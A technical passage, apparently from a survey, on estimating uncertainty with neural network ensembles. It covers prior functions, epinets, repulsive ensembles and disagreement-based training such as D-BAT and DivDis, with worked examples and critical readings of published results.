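The lemma applies to linear models, and the output of a very wide network is almost linear in the changes to its weights, because training needs to change each weight only slightly. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses the infinite-width limit to work out which prior function an ensemble needs.

Two kernels, functions that relate pairs of inputs, describe an infinitely wide network. The first, 𝒦, is the covariance between the outputs of randomly initialised networks at two inputs. The second is the neural tangent kernel, Θ, which describes how much a correction at one input changes the output at another. An ensemble trained with squared error samples from a Bayesian posterior only if the two kernels are proportional, and in general they are not, because

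Θ = 𝒦 + the contribution of all weights before the last layer.

The starting functions lack the variance of the second term. He and colleagues supply it by adding an untrainable random function to each member,

δ(x) = ∇f(x, w₀) · w*,

where w₀ is the member's starting weights, ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and w* is a second random draw with the last layer set to zero. The extra computation is negligible. With this addition, infinitely wide members trained on noiseless data are exact samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. When the data are noisy, the method also needs the perturbed targets and the penalty from the lemma.

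At an input that training doesn't affect, standard members keep a variance of 𝒦(x, x), while the modified members keep the larger Θ(x, x). Bobby He and colleagues proved that their modified ensembles make more conservative predictions than standard ones in the infinite-width limit. Their finite networks closely matched the exact posterior where they could compute it, and outperformed standard ensembles in several tests on OOD inputs. The posterior is exact only for a prior with covariance Θ, though, and the architecture, rather than knowledge of the task, determines Θ.

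### Fitting a random network

A related method, introduced in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek et al., 2020), estimates uncertainty without using the labels. It draws a random network and trains a second one to reproduce its outputs on the training inputs. The two should agree near the training data, and the gap between them on a new input measures the uncertainty. A separate network, trained in the ordinary way, makes the predictions.

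In the two-state model without noise, the fitted network would match the random one at A, so the gap there would be zero. At B the fitted network would stay at zero, so the gap would be the random network's value, whose square averages 1. These mean squared gaps, 0 at A and 1 at B, equal the posterior variances. The labels aren't needed here because the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with known noise depends on where the observations are, not on their values.

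Ciosek and colleagues proved that their uncertainty estimates never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that the estimates shrink to zero as data accumulate. The first guarantee rules out overconfidence relative to that algorithm, but the algorithm itself can be overconfident if its prior doesn't suit the task.

### Epistemic neural networks

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) replaces the separate members with one network that takes an extra random input, the epistemic index z. How much the prediction varies with z for a fixed input x takes the place of disagreement between members. An ordinary ensemble is a special case in which z is the member's number.

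Their main design adds a small network, the epinet, to a conventional base network:

prediction = base(x) + learnable(features of x, z) + prior(features of x, z).

The features are the base network's internal values, and the prior part is a fixed random network. As with randomized prior functions, training has to cancel the effect of the prior part where there are data, but here it must do so for every likely value of z. The user runs the base network once and can then sample many values of z with little extra computation. The training signal from the epinet doesn't pass back into the base network, so the epinet can also supplement an already trained network.

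The researchers judged these networks on joint predictions, which assign probabilities to combinations of labels. Suppose a network gives "rabbit" and "duck" a probability of 0.5 each for a drawing. If the drawing is ambiguous and each person independently picks a label at random, each of the four combinations of two people's labels has a probability of 0.25. If everyone would give the same label but the network hasn't learned which, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have a probability of 0.5. When both people answer "rabbit", the first joint prediction has a log loss of 1.39 and the second 0.69. Scoring one label at a time would give a loss of 0.69 per label in both cases.

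On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a standard image network with an epinet had a lower joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks and used fewer parameters than two of those networks. Adding the epinet hardly changed accuracy on single images. Joint log loss is a stricter test than accuracy, but a good score on photographs similar to the training data doesn't show how the network would behave on unfamiliar ones.

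In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) tested prior functions and bootstrapping, the two ingredients of the original algorithm, because others had questioned whether they were needed. Theory and experiments both showed that prior functions can significantly improve an ensemble's joint predictions. Bootstrapping helped further when the ratio of signal to noise varied between inputs. This fits the earlier argument for bootstrapping in reinforcement learning, that adding the same amount of noise to every target would ignore differences between states.

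### Choosing the prior function

Most early work used randomly initialised networks as prior functions, largely because they were convenient. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Li, 2023) plots ten members built this way over a single input. They are nearly straight lines, and most pass close to zero at the centre. Independent draws can also produce two similar prior functions by chance, which matters in a small ensemble.

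Weng and Li therefore trained the prior functions before the agent saw any data. They rewarded each member for preferring different actions from the ensemble's median and for having a strongly curved output, and they penalised large values. They then froze the trained priors. On a chain problem and classic control tasks, their agents learned faster than agents with random priors. But the members are no longer independent draws from a prior distribution, so the lemma would not apply to them even in a linear model.

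When prior functions are nearly straight, a network that cancels one at two clusters of data will tend to cancel it everywhere between them, because two points determine a straight line. Diaz-Bone and colleagues observed the resulting loss of spread on a synthetic regression task, where both a plain ensemble of ten and one whose prior functions were standard two-layer networks became confident in the gaps between clusters.

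They replaced the standard networks with sums of cosines that have random frequencies and phases. Such sums approximate a Gaussian process with a kernel of the user's choice, for example

correlation between two inputs = exp(−distance² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the function changes. Under exact inference with prior variance 1, a single noiseless observation leaves a variance of 1 − exp(−distance²/ℓ²) at other inputs. That is 0.22 at half a length scale, 0.63 at one and 0.98 at two. In the experiment the ensemble with this prior kept its spread in the gaps, and the spread grew with distance from the data. The test function came from a Gaussian process too, which favours a prior of this kind. The user also has to choose ℓ and needs a meaningful distance between inputs, which raw pixels often don't provide.

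A prior function can also encode knowledge of the task. Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, trained the prior part of an epinet to imitate random functions from a Gaussian process. They first transformed these functions so that their values were bounded and skewed, like real measurements of how strongly molecules bind. They then froze the prior part and trained the rest of the network as usual.

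They tested it on a search for molecules that inhibit EGFR, a protein. The pool held about 46,000 molecules, of which 13,201 were publicly reported inhibitors and the rest were computer-generated decoys. In each of 50 rounds, the program selected 25 molecules, received their potency values and retrained. For each prior, the table uses the selection rule that worked best and compares the ten best molecules found with the ten best from random selection. The improvement is the reduction in the concentration needed for inhibition.

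| Prior function | Improvement over random selection |
|---|---|
| None (choose the highest predictions) | 2.8 times |
| Linear | 5.9 times |
| Random cosines | 7.1 times |
| Pretrained | 9.0 times |

With the pretrained prior, the program needed about a fifth as many rounds to match the best molecule found by choosing the highest predictions. Wang-Henderson and colleagues had labelled the decoys with a function from a random process similar to the one used for pretraining, so the prior suited this task better than it might suit a real search. The pretrained version also left out the base network, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this change from that of the prior. In a separate synthetic test, the three priors scored about the same on single predictions, but the cosine and pretrained priors did better than the linear one on joint predictions.

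A prior can also be placed on the data instead of the function. In *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, Vashishtha (2026) trains each member on the real observations plus a set of invented ones, all randomly weighted. The invented observations differ between members and come from a distribution the user chooses. With n real observations and prior strength α, the invented ones receive an expected (α + 1)/(α + 1 + n) of the total weight. For α = 3, this is 4% with 96 real observations and about 0.004% with 100,000.

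Vashishtha tested this on a two-dimensional regression task with data in a ring around an empty centre. He measured disagreement as mutual information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Method | Empty centre | Ring of data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data | 1.41 | 0.18 | 8.0 |
| Randomized prior functions | 0.54 | 0.14 | 3.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 4.8 |

Prior functions nearly doubled the deep ensemble's disagreement in the centre but raised it by a larger factor on the ring. The high value for invented data is partly a result of the setup. Vashishtha scattered the invented inputs over the whole square, including the centre, and gave them targets with a standard deviation of 1.5, although the real curve stayed between −1 and 1. Members trained on widely different targets in the centre will disagree there.

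On a version of Osband's grid with N = 20, an agent using invented data learned the right policy in about 600 episodes, compared with about 5,200 for an ensemble with randomized prior functions. It needed only one network because it trained on a new set of invented points before each episode. It also solved the grid at N = 50. When Vashishtha removed the invented data, the agent failed in all ten runs at N = 20. The invented rewards were uniform between 0 and 1, the largest real reward, so the estimated reward in unvisited cells far exceeded the small penalty for reaching them.

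## Repulsive ensembles, which push members apart during training

Anchors and prior functions give each member its own source of randomness, but neither method compares the members with each other, so two can still end up alike by chance. A repulsive ensemble trains its members together and adds a term that pushes each one away from any others that resemble it. D'Angelo and Fortuin proposed the form used in the studies below and argued that the right kind of repulsion turns ensemble training into Bayesian inference.

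### The push between two members

Ordinary training moves a member's weights uphill on the log of their posterior probability. D'Angelo and Fortuin subtract a second term, so that at each step

change in wᵢ = ε × [ ∇ log posterior(wᵢ) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ].

Here wᵢ stands for the weights of member i, ε is the step size, ∇ is the gradient with respect to wᵢ, and the sums run over all members, including i itself. The kernel k measures how similar two members are. A common choice is

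k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−distance² / h),

which equals 1 for identical members and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its gradient points from member i towards member j, so subtracting it moves i away from j.

Suppose that there are two members with one weight each, and that h = 1. A member's kernel value with itself is always 1, so at distance d the push on each member is

2d × exp(−d²) / (1 + exp(−d²)).

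At distance 1 the push is 0.74/1.37, or about 0.54. At distance 3 it is only 0.0007, so the members hardly affect each other. With h = 9, the push at distance 3 would be 0.18, roughly 240 times as strong. The length scale, which h controls, therefore strongly affects how varied the ensemble becomes.

D'Angelo and Fortuin set h from the median distance between members and updated it during training, which worked better than tuning a single fixed value. Two members then count as similar if they are close relative to the ensemble's median distance. The rule uses only distances between members, so it does not account for how wrong they are.

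### Comparing outputs instead of weights

Two members can be far apart in weight space and still compute the same function, for example when one is a copy of the other with its hidden units in a different order. The repulsion between them in weight space may then be almost zero, and training can even reduce a member's repulsion by moving it towards such a copy.

D'Angelo and Fortuin's second version works in function space. It computes each member's outputs on a batch of inputs, written fᵢ for member i, and applies the kernel to those outputs. Training can only change weights, though, so the method has to translate the push on the outputs into a push on the weights. It does this with the Jacobian Jᵢ, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight:

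change in wᵢ = ε × Jᵢᵀ × [ ∇ log posterior(fᵢ) − Σⱼ ∇k(fᵢ, fⱼ) / Σⱼ k(fᵢ, fⱼ) ].

The gradients inside the brackets are now with respect to the outputs. For example, if a model predicts w × x and the batch contains only x = 2, members with weights of 1 and 1.5 predict 2 and 3. Their outputs are 1 apart, so the push on each output is 0.54. Since the prediction changes by 2 for each unit of weight, the push on each weight is 2 × 0.54 = 1.08.

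### Two older methods that share gradients

The idea of repelling members with a kernel comes from Stein variational gradient descent, which Liu and Wang proposed in 2016. Their update for member i is

change in wᵢ = ε × (1/n) Σⱼ [ k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ∇ log posterior(wⱼ) + ∇k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ],

where n is the number of members and the gradients are with respect to wⱼ. The second term is again a push. The first is different, because each member follows an average of all the members' gradients, weighted by similarity, instead of its own.

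Suppose the posterior for one weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the kernel is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two members, and the members sit at −0.5 and 0.5. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's method, the posterior pulls the right-hand member inwards with strength 0.5 and repulsion pushes it outwards with strength 0.54. In Stein variational gradient descent, the other member's gradient points the opposite way and cancels part of the pull, which leaves a pull of 0.16 against a push of 0.37. Both methods move the members apart, but Stein variational gradient descent, the older method, does so faster.

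D'Angelo and Fortuin object to the averaging when the posterior has several peaks, because a member climbing one peak can receive gradients from members climbing another. They also object to the function-space version by Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019). That version averages gradients according to how similar the members' outputs are on a batch, then converts the result using only member i's Jacobian. Two functions that are close on a few inputs may differ a lot elsewhere, so the method can mix gradients from very different members.

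### The argument that repulsion is Bayesian

The argument treats a very large ensemble as a cloud of points in weight space with density ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are the same, measures how far this cloud is from the posterior. If the distance between two clouds depends on how far their points would have to travel to turn one into the other, the divergence falls most steeply when every point moves with velocity

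∇ log posterior(w) − ∇ log ρ(w).

The first term moves each point toward higher posterior density, and the second moves it away from crowded regions. Once ρ equals the posterior, the two terms cancel everywhere and the points stop moving.

A real ensemble has to estimate ρ from its members. The simplest way is to place a copy of the kernel on each member and average the copies. The gradient of the log of that average equals the normalised sum in the update rule, which is why D'Angelo and Fortuin divide by the summed kernel. Without the division, the push would still separate the members, but this argument that they approach the posterior would no longer hold.

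The result is exact only in the limit of small steps and infinitely many members, with a kernel that narrows as members are added. D'Angelo and Fortuin derived no bound on the error of a finite ensemble. They also left the effect of the Jacobian in the function-space version to future work, so the guarantee is less complete for that version, which performed better in most of their tests of uncertainty.

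### What a few members can achieve

A model with one weight, whose posterior is again normal with mean 0 and variance 1, shows how much variance a small ensemble loses. Without repulsion, every member would converge to 0, leaving no spread. With repulsion, the members settle where it balances the posterior's pull toward 0. Solving for those positions gives the following variances.

| | 2 members | 5 members | Infinitely many |
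|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsion with kernel exp(−d²) | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Repulsion with kernel exp(−10d²) | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Random draws from the posterior (average) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With the wider kernel, even an infinite ensemble has only half the posterior's variance. The density estimate blurs the members' distribution, and training matches this blurred version to the posterior. Narrowing the kernel nearly removes the error for an infinite ensemble but increases it for two members, because they stop repelling each other while they are still close together. With five members, both kernels give about half the variance of five posterior draws. Stein variational gradient descent would do slightly better with two members and the wider kernel, giving a variance of 0.40.

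A neural network's weights have thousands of dimensions or more, and a density estimate from five or ten points is far cruder in such a space. The ensemble may still have a useful spread, because its members can settle on different peaks, but the convergence argument doesn't establish that the spread is the right size. In their neural network experiments, D'Angelo and Fortuin used between 20 and 100 members. They also acknowledge that the simple kernel average can be a poor estimate. When they drew 100 samples from a two-dimensional normal distribution, the near-perfect fits they reported came from Stein variational gradient descent and two more elaborate estimates of the density gradient.

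### Repulsion on the training inputs

Function-space repulsion compares the members on a set of inputs, for which D'Angelo and Fortuin used batches of the training data. Every member has to fit the same labels on these inputs, so the posterior term pulls their outputs together while the kernel pushes them apart. Neither term measures what the members predict on other inputs.

Small differences on the training data can still grow into large ones away from it. Suppose the data lie between x = 0 and x = 1, and two members fit straight lines with slopes of 1 and 1.2 that cross at x = 0.5. The lines differ by at most 0.1 within the data, so both may well fit noisy targets about equally well, but they differ by 0.9 at x = 5. Repulsion on the training inputs would help keep such a pair apart.

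In classification with clean labels, members have less room to differ on the training data. On the images that Shah and colleagues built by stacking digits and vehicles, two members could respond to the repulsion by assigning the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97. Both could do this using only the digit, and they would then give the same confident answer for a zero stacked with a truck.

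The function-space update also never moves weights that have no effect on the training outputs, such as those attached to a corner pixel that is always black, because their derivatives are zero. Unlike anchoring, it therefore doesn't control how much these weights vary between members. Evaluating the kernel on inputs outside the training set instead would be close to training for disagreement on unlabelled data, which the next section covers.

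### Results on curves and images

Repulsive ensembles succeeded most clearly on a regression task with one input. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained ensembles of 50 small networks on points from a noisy curve, 45 with inputs between 1.5 and 2.5 and 45 with inputs between 4.5 and 6. The plain ensemble and both methods that repelled members in weight space were too confident in the gap between the clusters, even with 50 members. The function-space methods, including that of Wang and colleagues, produced a spread very close to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference sampler for the posterior.

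In a second test, 200 points formed five clusters on a ring. All the weight-space methods were confident far from the data, where their members had nearly collapsed to one classifier. This time Wang and colleagues' method had the same fault. D'Angelo and Fortuin's function-space ensembles were confident near the clusters and uncertain elsewhere.

Results for image classifiers were less consistent. The researchers trained 50 members on Fashion-MNIST, with handwritten digits as OOD inputs, and 20 members on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. They scored each image by the members' disagreement, measured here as the squared difference between each member's probabilities and the average, and separately by the entropy of the averaged prediction. Each detection figure is the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random test image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.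 For repulsion, the table shows the versions that use the simple kernel average.

| Method | Clothing: disagreement | Clothing: entropy | Photographs: disagreement | Photographs: entropy | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.975 | 0.958 | 0.736 | 0.843 | 85.6% |
| Varied weight decay | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.743 | 0.789 | 84.7% |
| Stein, weight space | 0.973 | 0.960 | 0.710 | 0.825 | 85.1% |
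| Stein, function space | 0.975 | 0.956 | 0.712 | 0.783 | 84.5% |
| Repulsion, weight space | 0.970 | 0.960 | 0.735 | 0.838 | 85.9% |
| Repulsion, function space | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.758 | 0.791 | 84.9% |

Repulsion in weight space did not improve detection by disagreement on either data set. Repulsion in function space improved it from 0.736 to 0.758 on the photographs. There, the members disagreed 1.75 times as much on house numbers as on test images, compared with 1.67 times in the plain ensemble. But function-space repulsion lowered detection by entropy from 0.843 to 0.791, and the plain ensemble's entropy remained the best detector. Accuracy also fell by 0.7 percentage points, perhaps partly because the function-space members trained at half the plain ensemble's learning rate.

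These results are weaker than D'Angelo and Fortuin suggest in their summary, where they write that all their methods improve on plain ensembles in accuracy and diversity. In the row for varied weight decay, the members were trained with different penalty strengths, and on the clothing data they matched function-space repulsion almost exactly. An ensemble can evidently gain this much without its members interacting during training.

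### Comparing features or input gradients

Any kernel that measures similarity between members can create repulsion, so it could compare features, the values that a network computes in its hidden layers, instead of weights or outputs. Two members may produce the same output from different features, so repulsion could separate their features without disturbing their fit to the labels. But features share a weakness with weights, because both depend on the order of the hidden units. Comparing features is more meaningful when the members share a final layer, since each hidden unit then has the same role in all of them.

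Input gradients avoid this weakness. They measure how much a network's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so they describe the function itself, and they say something about inputs just beyond the training data. A two-feature model of the stacked images shows what they add. Let the digit feature be −1 for a zero and 1 for a one, let the vehicle feature be −1 for a car and 1 for a truck, and let each member compute

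score = a × digit + b × vehicle,

with a positive score meaning a truck. The two features always agree in training. A member with a = 2 and b = 0 therefore gives the same score to every training image as one with a = 0 and b = 2, and function-space repulsion on those images cannot distinguish them. Their input gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2), a distance of 2.8. For a zero with a truck, their scores are −2 and 2.

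Now suppose both members start out relying almost entirely on the digit, with gradients of (2, 0) and (1.8, 0.2). Their outputs on the training images are still identical, so function-space repulsion is zero, but repulsion between the gradients pushes the second member further towards the vehicle without changing its fit.

On real images, the members can increase the distance in many other ways. They could become sensitive to different background pixels, or to different parts of the same digit, and still ignore the vehicle. Repulsion also has to overcome the strong preference for simple features that Shah and colleagues found. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to an input, so it may poorly predict how a member responds to an image from a different source. Training on input gradients also requires second derivatives, which add computation at every step.

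### Calibration tests in particle physics

Physicists have used repulsive ensembles to calibrate energy measurements in particle detectors and to infer cosmological parameters. The most detailed tests are of networks that approximate slow calculations. In *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the squared amplitude for two gluons producing two photons and a gluon. The squared amplitude determines how likely a collision outcome is. Their data set held 1.1 million simulated collisions. Because the slow calculation gives the right answer for each collision, they could compute the prediction error and divide it by the ensemble's estimated uncertainty. If the uncertainty is calibrated, these ratios follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

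Each member predicted the amplitude and estimated its own error, so the ensemble provided both these estimates and the spread between members as measures of uncertainty. The spread matched the distance between an individual member and the truth well, both with a tenth of the training data and with all of it. A Bayesian neural network trained for comparison was overconfident by about a factor of two on the full set.

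The average of many members should be more accurate than any one of them. If their errors were independent, the uncertainty of the average would be the members' spread divided by the square root of their number. Bahl and colleagues found that this formula understated the uncertainty more as they averaged more members, and concluded that the members were not independent enough.

The second kind of uncertainty, the average of the members' own error estimates, was much too large, because each member estimated the error of a single network and averaging had made the prediction more accurate. Multiplying the estimates by 0.27 corrected this. The estimates were still needed, because when the researchers added 10% noise to the targets, an ensemble that reported only its spread gave an uncertainty of about 1.4%.

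It is doubtful how much of this is due to repulsion, since Bahl and colleagues noted that the kernel had hardly any effect in their setup. They examined this directly in a follow-up, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2026). Their loss averages the fit over the examples in a batch and multiplies the repulsion by β/N, where N is the number of training examples (about 777,000 in their usual training set) and β = 1 is the value the Bayesian argument requires.

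The researchers varied β from 0 to 10 and the share of the data used for training from 1.2% to 80%. β made no visible difference to either uncertainty once the training set exceeded about a tenth of the data. With less data it made some difference, but the average error varied least between repeated runs when β was 0. These measurements used collisions of the same kind as the training data, so they don't show whether repulsion matters more on other kinds of data.

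They also found an error that repulsion did not correct. Networks with one hidden layer of 32 units overestimated large amplitudes, in the worst range by up to about a hundred times the true value. Every member made the same mistake, so averaging did not remove it and the spread did not reveal it. The architecture was too small for the task. Training for ten times as long did not help, but a larger network reduced the error by up to two orders of magnitude. In a separate test with ensembles of up to 128 members, the error of the average fell at first and then levelled off, which Bahl and colleagues attribute to the same kind of shared bias.

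In their test closest to OOD detection, the researchers removed all collisions with a total mass within 40 GeV of 200 GeV from the training data, then had the networks predict them. The repulsive ensemble's spread rose modestly inside the gap and returned to its usual level outside, while the Bayesian network's spread stayed higher across the whole range. The amplitude varies slowly in that region, so the predictions stayed accurate and the total uncertainty was larger than the actual error. The researchers did not run a plain ensemble on the same gap, so it is unclear whether the repulsion contributed to the rise.

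*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026), a review with small worked examples, compares repulsive ensembles with plain ones on a classification task with two crescent-shaped classes and a square cut out of the training data. Ten members with repulsion had a Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.057, against 0.060 for ten independent members and 0.047 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The scores varied by 0.007 to 0.010 between random seeds, so the gap between the two ensembles is too small to establish an advantage.

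The review's other example tests extrapolation. Haußmann and colleagues trained a repulsive ensemble and three other methods on a curve over a limited range, and checked how often their prediction intervals contained the true value. Within that range, all four came close to the stated rates. When the test also included points outside it, all four clearly missed them, including the Gaussian process. The review attributes this to modelling assumptions, which determine the width of the prediction intervals where there are no data.

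## Training members to disagree on unlabelled data

Comparing members' outputs on unlabelled inputs from another source can distinguish rules that give the same answers on every training input. The user trains each member to fit the training labels and adds a loss term that rewards members for answering differently on the unlabelled inputs, here called the disagreement inputs.

An early form appears in Zhang and Zhou (2009), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data to Enhance Ensemble Diversity*. They pointed out that two classifiers with perfect accuracy on the training set must agree on it, so making them differ there costs accuracy. Unlabelled data impose no such cost during training. In their method each member f outputs a number between −1 and 1, whose sign gives the label and whose size gives the confidence, and the ensemble minimises

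average error on the labelled data + γ × average of f₁(x) f₂(x),

where the second average covers all pairs of members and all unlabelled inputs, and γ sets its weight. Two members that both output 0.8 contribute 0.64, while outputs of 0.8 and −0.8 contribute −0.64.

Zhang and Zhou tested ensembles of simple linear classifiers on 25 data sets. With 20 members, the method was significantly more accurate than the same ensemble without the second term on 16 data sets and less accurate on 3, though most of the differences were below one percentage point. On two data sets with gains of more than two points, the members disagreed less on the test data after training than before it, so added disagreement may not explain those gains. The unlabelled inputs were a random part of the same data set as the labelled ones, so the experiments provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs, which became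 the main focus of two methods published in 2022.

### D-BAT, which adds one member at a time

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT, short for diversity-by-disagreement training. The user trains a first member in the ordinary way and then freezes it. A second member learns to fit the labelled data while paying a penalty for agreeing with the first on the disagreement inputs. With two classes, if the members give the first class probabilities p₁ and p₂, the penalty on one input is

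−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that two labels differ when one is drawn independently from each member's prediction. Suppose the first member gives p₁ = 0.9. If the second also gives 0.9, the expression equals 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. The penalty falls to 0.69 at p₂ = 0.5 and to 0.20 at p₂ = 0.1, so it is lower when the second member confidently chooses the other class than when it is unsure. If the first member is undecided, at p₁ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the second predicts, so it doesn't influence the second member's prediction on that input.

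With more than two classes, the method treats one member's predicted class as the first class and merges all the others into the second. A third member is penalised for agreeing with either of the first two. In a two-class task, it cannot disagree with both on inputs where they disagree with each other. If they give one class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the third member's total penalty is lowest at 0.5, so the penalty pushes it towards uncertainty.

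Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training the members together, but found it unstable and advise against it. In a small two-dimensional example, joint training produced two relatively simple rules, but they were more complex than those from sequential training and did not include the simplest one. Since the simplest rule may be the right one, the researchers preferred to keep it as the first member.

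### The worst case behind D-BAT

The argument for D-BAT starts from a quantity called discrepancy, which is the largest disagreement between two rules on new inputs. Suppose that some rule is correct on both the training data and the new inputs. The first member's error on the new inputs is then its disagreement with that rule. Nobody knows which rule it is, but it must be one of those that fit the training data, so

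error of the first member ≤ its largest disagreement with any rule that fits the training data.

The second member is meant to be the rule that disagrees most with the first while still fitting the training data. To make this trainable, Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the strict requirement to fit the data with an ordinary training loss and added a penalty for agreement, with an adjustable weight.

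On Shah and colleagues' images of stacked digits and vehicles, the first member learns the digit. If the disagreement inputs are zeros above trucks and ones above cars, a rule based on the vehicle disagrees with the first member on every image, so the bound on its error is 100%. The first member is wrong on all these images if the real task is to recognise vehicles, but it makes no errors if the real task is to recognise digits. The bound is 100% in both cases because the disagreement measures how wrong the first member could be if the real task were a different rule that also fits the training data.

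The second member may also disagree less than it could. D-BAT trains it with a smooth penalty instead of counting differing labels, and Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that this penalty isn't formally guaranteed to maximize that count. They proved that two related losses can fail to maximize it even in the ideal limit, but their proofs don't cover D-BAT's penalty.

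In the simplest case, D-BAT makes the second member use a different feature. Pagliardini and colleagues proved this for two yes-or-no features that both match the label in training, when the disagreement inputs contain only the combinations missing from training. In the stacked images, the first member labels a zero above a truck as a car, so the second must label it as a truck. The second must also label a one above a car as a car. With its answers on the training images, this means the second member classifies by vehicle.

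The proof assumes that the second member sees only the two features. A real network might learn to recognise that an image comes from the unlabelled collection, perhaps by its brightness, and predict the opposite of what the digit indicates there. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to promote different features when telling the two collections apart is easier than learning another rule. They found that large networks can distinguish the collections more readily and therefore need a smaller weight on the penalty.

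### DivDis, which makes the answers independent

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) raises a related objection to rewarding opposite answers. A classifier and its exact opposite disagree on everything, yet they use the same features. The paper's method, DivDis, instead trains members so that one member's answers carry no information about another's.

The members are heads, separate final layers on top of one shared network, and they train together. Each head learns to fit the training labels. On the disagreement inputs, a second term minimises the mutual information between each pair of heads:

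mutual information = Σ p(a, b) log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

Here p(a, b) is the share of inputs to which the first head gives label a and the second gives label b, p(a) and p(b) are the overall shares of inputs to which the first head gives a and the second gives b, and the sum runs over all pairs of labels. Training uses the heads' probabilities instead of definite labels. DivDis compares two heads across many inputs, and its mutual information is high when one head's label can be predicted from the other's. This differs from the mutual information that measures disagreement on a single input, which is high when members differ.

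A head that gives every disagreement input the same label has zero mutual information with any other head, even though it has learned nothing useful. A third, optional term discourages this by penalising the divergence between each head's label proportions and a reference, usually the proportions in the training data. If the reference is 50% for each class, the penalty is 0.69 for a head that always gives one label, but only 0.02 for one that splits its labels 60 to 40. In one test on bird photographs, this term raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 77.5% to 82.4%, but it made almost no difference in a test on celebrity faces.

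Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on two-dimensional data that many straight lines could separate. The heads' boundaries spread across the whole range of lines that fit the data, including the diagonal that ordinary training finds.

### Two losses, two different second rules

Suppose two members each split 100 disagreement inputs evenly between two classes. The table shows how the two losses change with the number of inputs the members label differently. The D-BAT loss assumes that each member gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9. The mutual information is calculated from the chosen labels rather than their probabilities.

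| Inputs on which the labels differ | D-BAT's average penalty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.71 | 0.693 |
| 20 | 1.41 | 0.193 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.193 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.693 |

D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the members differ on all 100 inputs. The mutual information between their labels is highest both in that case and when they agree on all 100, because one member's label then determines the other's. It is zero when each of the four possible pairs of labels occurs 25 times, which means the members differ on 50 inputs.

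The two methods therefore favour different second rules. D-BAT's best second rule disagrees with the first on every unlabelled input, while DivDis's disagrees on half of them. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* for linear rules in a two-dimensional task, using a version of DivDis that adds members in sequence. With the stacked images, the digit and vehicle rules disagree on every image if the unlabelled collection contains only zeros above trucks and ones above cars, and on half if it contains all four combinations equally. Which method recovers the vehicle rule thus depends on how the user collected the unlabelled images.

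Pagliardini and colleagues consider mutual information the wrong measure because it treats two members that always give opposite answers as having no diversity. Lee and colleagues' example of a classifier and its opposite shows why one might want this, since both use the same feature. But independent answers do not establish that two members use different features either. A head could follow the digit on bright images and reverse it on dark ones. If half the images are bright and brightness is unrelated to the digit, its answers would be independent of those of a head that always follows the digit, although both use the digit.

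D-BAT's penalty is a sum over single inputs, so it works on small batches, whereas mutual information depends on proportions across many inputs, which are hard to estimate from a small batch.

### Choosing a rule with a few labels

Training for disagreement produces candidate rules, but the unlabelled data isn't enough to tell which is right. The average of the candidates can be less accurate than a single ordinary network. Suppose the test set contains all four combinations of digit and vehicle in equal numbers, and an ensemble has two equally confident members, one using the digit and the other the vehicle. Their average is right when the digit and vehicle indicate the same label and tied otherwise, so breaking ties at random gives 75% accuracy. If the digit determines the correct label, an ordinary network that uses the digit is right every time.

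The pair is still valuable because it contains the right rule in both cases. The user needs the true label of only one image of a zero above a truck to know which member to keep, and that member is then always right. If the task is about vehicles and every member of an ordinary ensemble learned the digit, the ensemble has no correct member to choose, and extra labels could only show that all of them are wrong.

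DivDis makes this selection its second stage. The user can label a random sample of the target inputs, meaning those on which the model will have to work, and keep the head with the highest accuracy. For N heads whose best two differ in error rate by Δ, Lee and colleagues proved that

2 × [log(2N) − log δ] / Δ²

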